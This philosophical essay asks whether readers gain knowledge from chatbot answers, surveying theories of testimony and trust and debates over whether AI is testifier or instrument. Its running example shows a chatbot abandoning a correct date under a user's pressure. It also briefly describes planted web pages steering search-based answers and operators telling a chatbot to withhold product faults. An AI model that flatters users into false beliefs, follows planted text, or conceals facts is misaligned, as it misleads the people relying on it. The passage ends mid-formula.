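# Trust, manipulability and whether an AI system's outputs can count as knowledge

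## What it means to trust a source and to know something from it

Many people now get much of their everyday information from AI chatbots. Whether a reader can come to know something from a chatbot's answer is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers have long asked the same question about what other people tell us. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or last night's football came from somebody's word, and philosophers have long disagreed about how far a listener has to trust a speaker to learn from them. Chatbots complicate the question because they are steerable, which means that their answers can change even when the facts and the evidence have not. The user's wording can change an answer, and so can a stranger's web page or an instruction from the company that runs the system.

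Suppose three people ask the same chatbot what year the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge west of Edinburgh, opened. It opened in 1890, after eight years of building. Ruth gets the answer 1890 and believes it. Daniel gets the same answer but insists the year was 1882, and after he protests twice, the chatbot apologises and agrees with him. Leila asks a month later. By then, the chatbot searches the web before it answers, and a stranger has published a page of invented local history that gives the opening as 1882. The search finds that page along with several accurate ones, but the answer happens to follow an accurate one, and Leila reads 1890. What can each of them claim to know?

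### Knowledge and what can undo it

*The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the traditional definition of knowledge, on which a person S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. Daniel does not meet the truth condition. The bridge did not open in 1882, so he does not know that it did, however sure he feels. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who calls tails for no reason and turns out to be right did not know that the coin would land tails.

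Epistemologists disagree about what justification is. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is inside the believer's mind, such as her evidence. On that view, Ruth needs some reason to believe the chatbot, perhaps a memory of earlier answers that proved correct. Externalists let facts outside her mind count as well. Process reliabilists, who are externalists, ask whether the way she formed her belief tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. If chatbots nearly always get the dates of famous bridges right, Ruth may be justified even if she has never considered how reliable they are. A source is reliable in this sense when it gives true answers in a high share of cases of a stated kind. The kind must be stated because a chatbot may be excellent on famous bridges, poor on the opening hours of a village shop, and worse still on any subject when the user is arguing with it.

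(There is also a loose use of "know" that asks only for true belief. A teacher who wonders how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria just counts the correct answers. Ruth and Leila both know the year in that sense, but epistemologists mostly argue about the stricter one.)

Leila's case is the hard one, because her belief is true and she has as much reason for it as Ruth has. But in 1963 Edmund Gettier published examples of justified true belief that do not seem to be knowledge, because the believer was right by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described one around 770, in which thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk to the spot and find water under a rock. Alvin Goldman's 1976 example is closer to Leila's situation. Henry drives through a county full of barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road, and happens to look at the one real barn. He is right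 and has no cause for suspicion, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at any of the others.

No repair of the traditional definition has won wide acceptance since. On most proposals, knowledge is true belief with the right kind of support, and support that reaches the truth by luck does not count. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, states the requirement as safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. It is not obvious whether Leila's belief meets this requirement. One bad page among several good ones poses much less risk of error than a county full of façades, but how close she came to reading 1882 depends on how the search ranked the pages.

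A person can also lose the justification they had for a belief. A defeater is information that removes or reduces a belief's justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two main types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, as when Ruth opens a railway history and finds a different year. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the grounds for the belief don't support it. In the standard example, a factory visitor sees widgets that look red on an assembly line, then hears from the superintendent that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

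If Ruth sees the chatbot give way to Daniel, she acquires an undercutting defeater, even though she learns nothing about the bridge. The defeater is probably only partial, since nobody was pressing the chatbot when it answered her. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the visitor carries a widget out of the coloured light and it still looks red, the lamps are no longer a reason to doubt its colour. Similarly, if Ruth finds 1890 in the railway history, she is entitled to believe that date even if she still thinks the chatbot gives way under pressure.

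Leila has seen nothing of the kind, but some philosophers also count facts that the believer has never heard of as defeaters. These leave the belief justified but keep it from being knowledge, because the justification would collapse if the believer learned of them. But some such facts are misleading. In a well-known example by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother is telling people that Tom was abroad and his twin was in the library. She is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Learning of her statement would shake the witness's belief, but most people want to say that the witness knew Tom stole the book. A false page about the Forth Bridge that no chatbot ever retrieves seems similar to Mrs Grabit's story. A false page that the chatbot did retrieve, and might have followed, seems more like the façades, because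 it bears on how Leila got her answer.

A person can also lose justification because of doubts they ought to have but don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls these normative defeaters, and calls doubts the person actually has psychological defeaters. A user who has read several good reports of strangers tampering with chatbot answers on some subject, and dismisses them, has a normative defeater for trusting those answers.

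This section concerns what the reader of an output can know. Whether the model itself knows anything is a separate question with its own literature. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) works out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model. One is very demanding, since the model must accept everything that follows from a claim and nothing that contradicts it. Under the most extreme reading of another, the model knows whatever it outputs. The paper also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions. We can decide whether a reader gains knowledge from a model without settling that dispute, because people learn the temperature from thermometers even though thermometers don't know anything.

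### Telling, relying and trusting

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone something, in speech or writing, so that they may believe it because they were told it. If a reader follows a proof and sees for herself that it works, her belief in the theorem does not rest on testimony, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Definitions differ beyond this rough idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* shows. C. A. J. Coady requires a testifier to have the relevant competence, authority or credentials, and to offer the statement as evidence to people who need it. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two kinds of testimony. Speaker testimony requires that the speaker reasonably intend to convey the information. Hearer testimony requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication as conveying it, so people can learn from words whatever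 the speaker meant by them. Hearer testimony clearly accommodates machines more easily, but it still requires an act of communication, and whether a chatbot performs any is debatable.

Believing what a source says involves relying on it. To rely on something is to act or believe on the expectation that it will do its job, without assuming anything about its motives. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the starting point for most later work on the subject, distinguishes trust from reliance. Her example is a shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying and count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They rely on the shop without trusting the people in it. Trust, in Baier's account, is reliance on another person's good will, which is why its failure feels different from a failure of mere reliance.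 Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

Pritchard distinguishes two kinds of trust. Object trust is reliance on a device or instrument, such as a parachute or a weather app, whose failure disappoints us. Interpersonal trust is reliance on a person that also depends on their sincerity or commitment, so their failure can be a betrayal. Relying on a person is not always interpersonal trust. A client may know that his tax adviser is slapdash and rely on him anyway, because the adviser's boss audits the work.

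"Sincerity or commitment" replaces Baier's "good will" here because her version has drawn heavy criticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. The betrayal half of the contrast also needs care. Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a paper on how later philosophers have read her, objects that most of them dropped the second part. A stranger who tells you the wrong time has let you down, but it would be absurd to call that betrayal. The paper puts trust in experts among the kinds that can fail without betrayal, and reserves betrayal for relationships that depend on loyalty. This seems right for sources of information, so the useful test is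 whether the source can let the reader down at all, in a way that a stopped clock cannot.

It is unclear which kind of trust applies to chatbots. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool", which would make object trust the relevant kind. But a chatbot answers like a knowledgeable person, and Pritchard observes that people often trust it as they would trust one. When Daniel discovers his mistake, he may well feel that the chatbot flattered him, though whether that feeling makes sense is disputed.

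Trust is an attitude towards a source, whereas a source is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone gives it. People sometimes trust swindlers and distrust honest strangers. Figures on how many people trust chatbots therefore measure people's attitudes, not whether chatbots deserve trust. Trust can even be reasonable but misplaced, when someone has good evidence that a source is trustworthy and it is not. People can also rely on what they distrust. A climber with nothing else to hold may grab the hand of a partner she distrusts, and many people who say they distrust chatbots presumably act on their answers.

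### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. The developer trains the model by having it predict what comes next in passages from an enormous body of writing, and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. After a lot of training, the model will continue "The Forth Bridge opened in" with "1890", because that is how writers mostly continue it. Training does not produce a file of facts with a source listed for each one.

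A model at this stage can continue any text, including a bad quiz or a conspiracy theory. Developers then train it to answer questions, using conversations and a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate or compare sample answers, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, described the first version of OpenAI's document as guidelines for this process. Raters generally prefer accurate answers when they can recognise them. They may also like answers that agree with them, which is one possible source of the behaviour that Daniel met. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, improvements in capability increasingly come from training after the initial stage.

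When a user types a question, the model receives other text along with it, and all of this text together is the prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) describes the input as a list of messages, each labelled with a role: platform, developer, user, assistant or tool. The prompt usually opens with instructions that the user never sees, written by the operator, the company that runs the particular service. (OpenAI calls an outside company that builds on its models a "developer", though most people would use that word for OpenAI itself.) Notes that the product has saved about the user may come next, followed by the conversation so far and then the new question. The model writes its answer a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. The choice of fragments normally involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

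Many chatbots also search the web. The software sends a query and copies passages from the pages it finds into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from that prompt. Searching lets the model report events that happened after its training. It also meant that the invented local history could end up in Leila's answer.

Three parties can therefore steer what a reader sees. The person asking does it through wording, insistence and saved preferences, often without meaning to. Daniel, for example, sincerely believed that 1882 was correct. Outsiders do it by writing text that the system reads, which requires no access to the user's account or the company's computers. If they publish text where a chatbot will retrieve it, in order to change what it tells other people, that text is planted content. Planting it is manipulation, which means deliberately steering the system toward a chosen answer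 whether or not it is true. The developer or operator has the most ways to steer, since it controls the training, the hidden instructions and the choice of search engine, though it may use them for something as harmless as a house style.

Developers try to rank these influences by authority. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives OpenAI's ranking as platform, developer, user, guideline and, last, untrusted text. But the ranking determines only which instructions the model should follow when they conflict. A web page that states a false date gives no instruction, so ranking the page low does little to protect against the error.

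As a safeguard against its own influence, OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use hidden system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover products that other firms build on the same models. In the same document, OpenAI makes truthfulness a default that only an explicit instruction can override, reasoning that this keeps any change of factual stance in the open. This works when the user gives the instruction, but an operator's explicit instruction can sit in a part of the prompt that the user never sees. OpenAI also describes the whole specification as a target that its released models do not yet fully meet.

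## Arguments about human testimony: must you trust a speaker to learn from them?

Philosophers worked out the main arguments about trust and knowledge with human speakers in mind. Nearly all of them accept that people can learn from what others tell them, but they disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe a speaker. Only some of their answers involve trust.

### Hardwig's physicists

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but he doesn't have time to look into them all, and some would be beyond his ability anyway. He tried and failed to master first-year calculus, so he suspects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity.

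Hardwig thinks such beliefs can still be rational, because B can have a good reason to believe a claim, p, just by having good grounds for thinking that someone else, A, has good reasons to believe it. He holds that B's reason is not evidence for p, because learning that A has studied the question doesn't strengthen the case for p and only gives B evidence that A knows what she is talking about. This is debatable, since a patient who learns that a competent doctor has diagnosed pneumonia does seem to have evidence of pneumonia. Hardwig expects this objection and replies that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

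His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produces a kind of short-lived particle. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. One of those groups, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. Nobody could have checked the whole paper, because doing so would have taken more than a lifetime and the result would have been obsolete long before the check was finished.

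Hardwig offers two conclusions and lets the reader choose. One is that a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that the community of physicists knows the result but no individual physicist does. The only alternative is to deny that large-scale science produces knowledge, which he finds unattractive.

Hardwig's 1985 paper is about authority and deference. In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), he further concluded that scientists who cannot check a colleague's evidence have to trust the colleague, so what they know depends on other people's honesty as well as their skill. This conclusion is less secure than the earlier argument. The physicists plainly rely on one another, but a physicist might rely on a colleague without trusting them, because a rival group will soon measure the same thing or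 because fraud ends careers. *Gender and Trust in Science* (2002) objects that Hardwig overlooks the part communities play in guaranteeing trustworthy testimony. It adds that the people who seem credible may not be the ones who deserve trust.

Hardwig made a similar point about communities in 1985. He wrote that bias and bad faith matter less among peers, because peers will find them out. A layperson usually can't detect them, so she may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from others in the field. Otherwise, Hardwig thinks, she should defer even when her own objection still seems good to her.

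### Earning the right to believe, or starting with it

Hardwig's layperson needs good reasons to think well of the expert. Reductionists say that such reasons must ultimately come from the hearer's own experience. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, traces this view to David Hume, as is usual, though a minority of scholars read Hume differently. Hume attributed our confidence in witnesses to the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". The position is called reductionism because it reduces testimony to other sources of belief. Suppose a friend says that he has a new puppy. You hear him say it, remember that such reports have usually been true, and infer that he has a puppy.

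Elizabeth Fricker, a leading modern reductionist, argues that a hearer should always assess the speaker. As DuVall summarises her 1994 account, a speaker is trustworthy on a given occasion if she is sincere and is competent about the matter in question. The hearer judges this by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, she may have lost her mind, or there may have been flying saucers. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation makes her both sincere and competent. Fricker considers it gullible to believe a speaker without any such assessment.

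Reductionists can call this trusting the speaker, but Faulkner (2020) points out in *Testimony and Trust* that it is trust only in the sense that a skater trusts the ice to hold, so the theory gives a misled hearer no grounds to feel betrayed.

C. A. J. Coady's main objection is that checking testimony is circular. To confirm what Alice says I may need Bill's word, to confirm that Bill is honest I may need Carly's, and Carly's record may depend on Alice. Nobody has time to verify much history or medicine in person. The objection works best against global reductionists, who require evidence that testimony in general is reliable. It is weaker against Fricker, a local reductionist, who asks only for reasons to believe a particular speaker on a particular occasion. A listener can sometimes check a single claim in person.

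The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to local reductionism. A traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without having a track record to consult, and Fricker herself came to exempt young children from the requirement. Evidence from social psychology also suggests that people are bad at noticing when a speaker is lying or mistaken. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber conclude that reductionists make justified belief too hard to achieve, since they expect hearers to get it by watching for signs of lying or error. It would be uncomfortable but not absurd for a reductionist to accept the findings and say that people are less justified than they suppose.

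Non-reductionists think that hearers have a default right to believe what they are told, which they can lose. Thomas Reid argued in the eighteenth century that if we believed only what we had first examined, most people could not find reasons for "the thousandth part of what is told them". He compared testimony with perception, where nobody has to prove that their eyes work before they believe what they see. He also thought that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe each other. More recently, Tyler Burge has argued that a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Coady also defends a default right to believe.

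Critics reply that such a right covers far too much. In one of Jennifer Lackey's examples, someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It contains a report, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but she also has no idea whether aliens use these words as we do or whether they tend to tell the truth, so it would be silly of her to believe it. Some non-reductionists add that a hearer must watch for warning signs. This requirement helps with anonymous bloggers, but it is less clear what would count as a warning sign in an alien's notebook.

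Trust has no larger role here than it did for the reductionists. Burge's hearer needs only to understand the statement and have no good reason to reject it. Faulkner argues that calling this "trusting the speaker" would just be shorthand for saying that the hearer believes without doubt or assessment.

### Taking someone's word

Assurance theorists think that both sides leave out what the speaker does for the hearer. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that when someone tells you something, you can believe the speaker as well as the statement. The speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this makes her utterance a different kind of reason for belief from ordinary evidence.

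Moran builds on a pair of cases from the philosopher Paul Grice. Suppose I show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph is evidence, and Mr X would have learned as much from it if he had found it lying around. Now suppose I draw the scene and show him the drawing. A drawing proves nothing by itself, so Mr X learns about the affair only if he sees that I am trying to tell him about it and takes that as a reason to believe me. Moran adds that Mr X has such a reason because I am making myself answerable for what I convey.

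Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust. On his definition, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer that p if and only if the hearer recognises that the speaker, in asserting p, intends him to gain access to a prima facie entitlement to believe p by recognising this very intention. A prima facie entitlement is one that holds unless something defeats it. The hearer acquires it if he then trusts the speaker, and otherwise he has declined the invitation. This is why, when a man obviously needs the time and a woman tells him it is noon, she may feel slighted if he ignores her word. She has no such complaint against a passer-by who merely overheard her. A speaker can assert something without inviting trust by adding "don't take my word for it" and saying where to look it up.

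Hinchman argues that a hearer's trust entitles him to believe a speaker only if she really is trustworthy on the subject and there is no good evidence against her that he ought to have. The hearer needs no evidence in her favour. Hinchman compares this with memory. If your memory is reliable about such things, remembering that you had cereal for breakfast can justify you in believing it, even if you have never collected evidence that your memory is reliable. Hinchman complains that reductionists count it as reasonable to take a speaker's word only when the hearer has enough evidence not to need her word, and that non-reductionists let people take the word of someone utterly untrustworthy.

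Liars offer assurances too, but Faulkner argues that trust itself can make it reasonable to accept an assurance. When you trust a speaker, you take an optimistic view of her, expect her to treat your reliance on her as a reason to tell you the truth, and presume that she will. This presumption is weaker than a belief and can survive some contrary evidence, as when a friend accused of a crime asks you to believe that she is innocent. If she knows she is innocent and tells you because you need to know, her assurance is genuine and your belief is justified. If she is lying, your belief is reasonable but unjustified, and you may not be able to tell which situation you are in.

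Lackey objects that people trust selectively, picking out speakers they already think are honest or likely to respond well to being trusted. Someone who trusted without any such beliefs would be right only by luck, so the beliefs seem to supply the justification that Faulkner attributes to trust. Faulkner allows that a hearer's background beliefs might be enough to justify every testimonial belief that people actually form. But he says that a hearer who trusts still bases her belief on the speaker's word and leaves the other evidence unused. This may well describe how people listen to their friends, but Faulkner has conceded that they could have learned the same things without trusting.

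Small children are also a problem for Hinchman's account. His hearer has to recognise an intention about his own recognition of that intention, and developmental research suggests that most children cannot do this until they are five or six. They learn a great deal from their parents before then. *Hinge trust* (Coliva 2025) uses Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe a more basic form of trust, which is involved in acquiring the certainties that all our inquiries take for granted. This might describe a toddler's trust better, but it no longer has much to do with a speaker giving her word.

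### The eavesdropper and the creationist teacher

In Lackey's example, Evelyn overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend doesn't know Evelyn is there and offers her no assurance. You and Evelyn are equally good at judging what people say, you know the same things about your friend, and neither of you has any reason for doubt. If your belief is no better supported than Evelyn's, the assurance that only you received seems to add no support.

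Hinchman accepts that an overhearer like Evelyn can learn from what she hears. She can treat the remark as a sign of what your friend believes, and if she has evidence that your friend is reliable about such things, she is entitled to believe it. Hinchman agrees with Fricker about hearers in Evelyn's position, but he claims that your entitlement comes instead from being told and trusting your friend.

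Assurance theorists also point to things that the person addressed may do and an eavesdropper may not. *Testimonial entitlement, norms of assertion and privacy* (2013) describes two of these, blaming the speaker for a falsehood and referring anyone who challenges the belief back to the speaker. People do seem to feel this difference, but a right to complain about bad information doesn't make the information more likely to be true.

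The assurance theorist does better if the speaker is an honest, well-informed stranger and neither you nor Evelyn has any evidence about her. On Hinchman's account, you may be entitled to believe her and Evelyn is not. It is hard to see why, since the stranger's honesty protects you both equally from error. Faulkner argues that when speakers' statements are reliable, it is because speakers decide to tell people what they know. Even if he is right, the explanation applies to anyone within earshot. You may have a small advantage, but only in understanding the stranger, because she chose her words for you and Evelyn might miss a joke.

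*Trust, Testimony, and Transmission* (Ólafsson, 2025) gives further cases in which knowledge passes from a speaker to a hearer without a shared intention that it should, including some where the transmission is unintended and some where it is resented.

Lackey's other case concerns Stella, a teacher whose creationist convictions keep her from believing that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read the relevant textbooks and teaches her fourth-grade class that it did. The pupils believe her, and most people would say that they now know it. Stella herself doesn't know it, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey uses the case against the view that a hearer can know something from testimony only if the speaker knows it too. It also causes trouble for accounts that depend on sincerity. Fricker's careful hearer, if he were in the class, would have to conclude that Stella was sincere,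 and he would be wrong. In Faulkner's account of successful trust, the speaker knows what she is saying, so the pupils' belief looks reasonable but unjustified. This is a strange result, since they were correctly taught from a sound textbook.

A trust theorist might reply that the pupils are learning from the textbook and that Stella is only relaying its contents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such disputes often depend on whether the counterexample involves belief based on testimony at all. Ólafsson argues that testimonial knowledge requires a basic epistemic achievement somewhere in the chain of testimony, though this achievement may fall short of knowledge. On that view, the work of the biologists behind the textbook could supply what Stella lacks.

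Moran's version of the theory offers another reply, because it centres on responsibility for the truth. Stella can take on that responsibility as the teacher, and a parent could rightly complain to her if the lesson were wrong. So the pupils can count on her commitment to teaching the subject properly, which is enough for interpersonal trust as defined earlier, even though they are mistaken about her sincerity. The reply is plausible for a schoolteacher, but it makes the assurance much more like a professional duty than a friend's word.

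Lackey draws the simpler conclusion that the reliability of a speaker's statements matters, whatever the speaker believes. Stella's statements about evolution are reliable because she follows the textbooks. How firmly she follows them matters too. If she came close that morning to teaching her own creed instead, her pupils could easily have ended up with a false belief, and it is doubtful that they know. (The case is also useful for thinking about machines, which may have no beliefs to be sincere about.)

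### Three readings of "precondition"

In her introduction to *Trust in Epistemology*, Dormandy (2020) observes that philosophers who study trust and philosophers who study knowledge have only begun to draw on each other's work. That may be one reason the claim that learning from others requires trust is so often left ambiguous. It can mean that the hearer must have a certain attitude, that the source must have certain qualities, or that the hearer must have a right to rely on the source.

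On the attitude reading, the hearer must trust the speaker. Assurance theorists support this reading, but only for what a hearer learns by taking someone's word. Hinchman and Faulkner both allow that the same person could learn the same fact by treating the words as evidence, as Evelyn does, so even on their accounts learning from a speaker doesn't always require trust. The wrong sort of trust can also prevent a hearer from gaining knowledge. Lackey describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin tells him truthfully that he is moving to Brooklyn. Lackey denies that Quinn knows this, because he would have believed it however much evidence he had that Kevin was lying. Hinchman would not call Quinn's attitude trust, since trust as he defines it includes a readiness to respond to signs that the speaker doesn't deserve it.

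On the trustworthiness reading, the source must deserve trust, whatever the hearer feels about it. Hinchman builds this into his account of when trust is reasonable, and Hardwig needs something like it, because his chains of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Burge goes further and holds that the speaker must know what she tells us. Lackey and the reliabilists support the reading only if "trustworthy" means reliable. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, offers a broadly reliabilist account of how the kind of trust that interested Hardwig can lead to knowledge. Stella's case favours this weaker requirement of reliability, because she is reliable about evolution even though she is insincere about it. If the source is not even reliable, a hearer may still believe something true and have good reasons for it, but she would be right by luck, like someone who happens to hear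 the truth from a habitual liar.

Finally, on the entitlement reading, the hearer must be entitled to rely on the source. Every theory here supports this, because it is close to the claim that knowledge requires justification, but they differ over where the entitlement comes from. For Hume and Fricker, the hearer earns it with evidence about the speaker, and Hardwig's layperson likewise needs good reasons to think the expert has done the work. For Reid, Coady and Burge, the hearer has it until something takes it away. Moran, Hinchman and Faulkner think a speaker can also offer it by giving her word. Evelyn can have this kind of entitlement without trusting anyone in the interpersonal sense.

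A speaker can be trustworthy even when a hearer is not entitled to rely on him. For example, if she reads in a normally accurate newspaper that a witness took a bribe, she is no longer entitled to rely on him, even if the newspaper is wrong and he is honest.

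## Arguments about machines: testifier, instrument or neither

Philosophers of testimony usually assume that the hearer is dealing with a speaker, but with a chatbot this is the first thing they dispute. When Ruth reads in a chatbot's answer that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, she may be doing something like taking a person's word, something like reading a thermometer, or something that has no settled name yet. Which of these she is doing affects what she should ask about her source. It makes sense to ask whether a person is honest, but the relevant questions about a thermometer are whether it works and who made it.

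### Reading a chatbot like a thermometer

Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, argues that relying on a speaker differs from relying on a mere mechanism such as a clock. He defines an instrument-based belief as one that a person forms by relying on an instrument's output or read-out. Freiman (2023) adopts this definition in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*.

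The contrast between testifiers and instruments comes from Goldberg's earlier work on testimony. In *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, Gerken gives its central claim as the view that the reliability of a hearer's belief depends partly on the speaker's thinking. Suppose a friend tells you that the last train leaves at 11.40. If she was guessing, your belief is badly formed, however carefully you listened. Goldberg treats clocks differently, since a clock can't be criticised as careless or irrational in the way your friend can.

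A chatbot seems to be an instrument, like a clock, at least if nobody can sensibly accuse it of carelessness. People can still learn from it, as they do from clocks. Goldberg argues in *Epistemically engineered environments* that our reliance on instruments rests on what we are entitled to expect of the people who design and make them. He applies this to Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, which happens to show the right time when someone looks at it. Most philosophers say this person has a justified true belief but not knowledge. Goldberg thinks her belief may not even be justified, if we are entitled to expect people to check their clocks and the owner of this one didn't. He adds that when an innovation affects how people use an instrument, they are entitled to expect someone to tell them. So if the company started feeding web pages into the answers Leila gets without telling her, her belief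 about the bridge might be unjustified as well as lucky.

A chatbot is hard to compare with a thermometer, which has a fixed scale that shows only temperatures and that everybody reads in the same way. Even that scale took a lot of work to establish. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, retell the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of early thermometers, in which water and mercury instruments gave the same readings at 0 and 100 degrees but different ones in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted the instruments until their readings matched as closely as possible, chose the best ones as a standard for the next generation, and repeated the process. It is hard to imagine doing this for a chatbot, which can produce any sentence on any subject.

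Freiman objects that philosophers designed their accounts of instruments for gauges and dials. The fuel in a car's tank causes the needle to point to half, and a driver with good eyesight and a working gauge can learn how much is left. These accounts cover the eyesight and the gauge, but they offer no way to assess a claim made in a sentence. The causal chain behind a chatbot's "1890" is also much longer than a fuel gauge's, and it runs through many writers, the model's training and chance.

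Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, replies that people have to interpret every instrument. Someone who sets a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late can see 1:55 and know that it is 1:45. An instrument needs to be stable, meaning that its output stays in a constant relation to the facts. The fast clock is stable, but nobody could learn the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. People already correct for known errors in chatbots' output in the same way. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated "defeat", in the philosopher's sense, into Japanese words for losing or losing a lawsuit, and anyone who knows this can substitute the right word.

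Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by how the reader treats the output. A reader who corrects for known quirks treats the chatbot as an instrument, while a reader who takes its answer at face value treats it as a testifier. This avoids deciding what chatbots are. But most people who ask a chatbot when something happened believe the answer, so it still matters whether a chatbot can testify.

### Could a machine testify?

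Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony". But she says a passenger who finds out a machine is speaking still has reason to believe the announcement, because it relays what is known. So people can learn from a machine even if it isn't a real testifier. A station announcement is based on a timetable, though, and a chatbot's output often has no source as definite as that.

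Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots really can testify, so people can trust them as sources of knowledge. According to Iizuka, Wheeler's test is whether the source can deceive people or withhold information when the situation calls for it, which some robots can do but a sundial can't. As a reliabilist, Wheeler holds that a robot's testimony justifies belief only if the robot is reliable.

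People have to worry about being deceived by speakers but not by sundials, so the ability to deceive is a relevant test for testifying, though it may seem an odd one. Iizuka doubts that ChatGPT has this ability. However, an operator can instruct a chatbot to say nothing about a product's faults, and it will then withhold that information from customers who ask. It is debatable whether the chatbot or the operator is deceiving them.

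Freiman and Miller take a middle position. They say that machines can give "quasi-testimony", which resembles human testimony in some conditions without being the same thing. They list four differences between the two:

- Machines are not imaginative or playful.
- Machines follow scripts and cannot easily change context.
- A small error in a machine's input can cause a large error in its output.
- A human testifier has moral worth, and a machine does not.

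The paper is older than ChatGPT, and its first two items no longer describe chatbots, which easily make jokes and change the subject. The point about small errors applies to them better. A chatbot may give a different year for the bridge's opening when you rephrase the question, whereas a person who knows the year will give the same one.

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) later proposed a separate concept for chatbots, "AI-testimony". He observes that philosophers usually expect a testifier to intend to testify, to be answerable for what they say, and to be someone a hearer can trust. He thinks no chatbot meets these requirements, so he gives AI-testimony three conditions of its own. First, the output must state a proposition or let the reader infer one. Second, an AI must have generated it and an algorithm must have delivered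 it, with no other person directly involved. Third, receiving it must feel to the reader much like hearing from a person, though this resemblance is a matter of degree.

These conditions exclude a recorded announcement, because no AI generated it. They also exclude a phone reading out a text message from your brother, because the message is his testimony. Leila's chatbot is harder to classify. It composed the sentence she read, but it took the year from a page somebody else wrote. It is unclear how much the chatbot can repeat before its answer becomes that writer's testimony.

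A more serious problem is that Freiman's formal definition of knowledge by AI-testimony is too broad. Under it, a person obtains such knowledge if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. A chatbot that picked a year at random and happened to produce the correct one, 1890, would satisfy the definition, but the reader would not know the date. The concept identifies a type of source, but it needs a further condition, such as reliability, to explain when that source gives knowledge.

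Freiman assigns trust and responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system, much as people who trust a bridge really trust its builders. He quotes Goldberg's remark that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. But Freiman leaves open how to divide responsibility among the many people behind a chatbot. He rejects the idea that a chatbot's answer is the joint testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training, because those writers never intended to tell Ruth anything and crediting them would draw attention away from the engineers.

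If readers do treat chatbots as testifiers, they may still ignore answers that look wrong. Iizuka works out how much this could help. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's output is true. Let *b* be the probability that the reader judges it correctly, by believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an output the reader believes is true is

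*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

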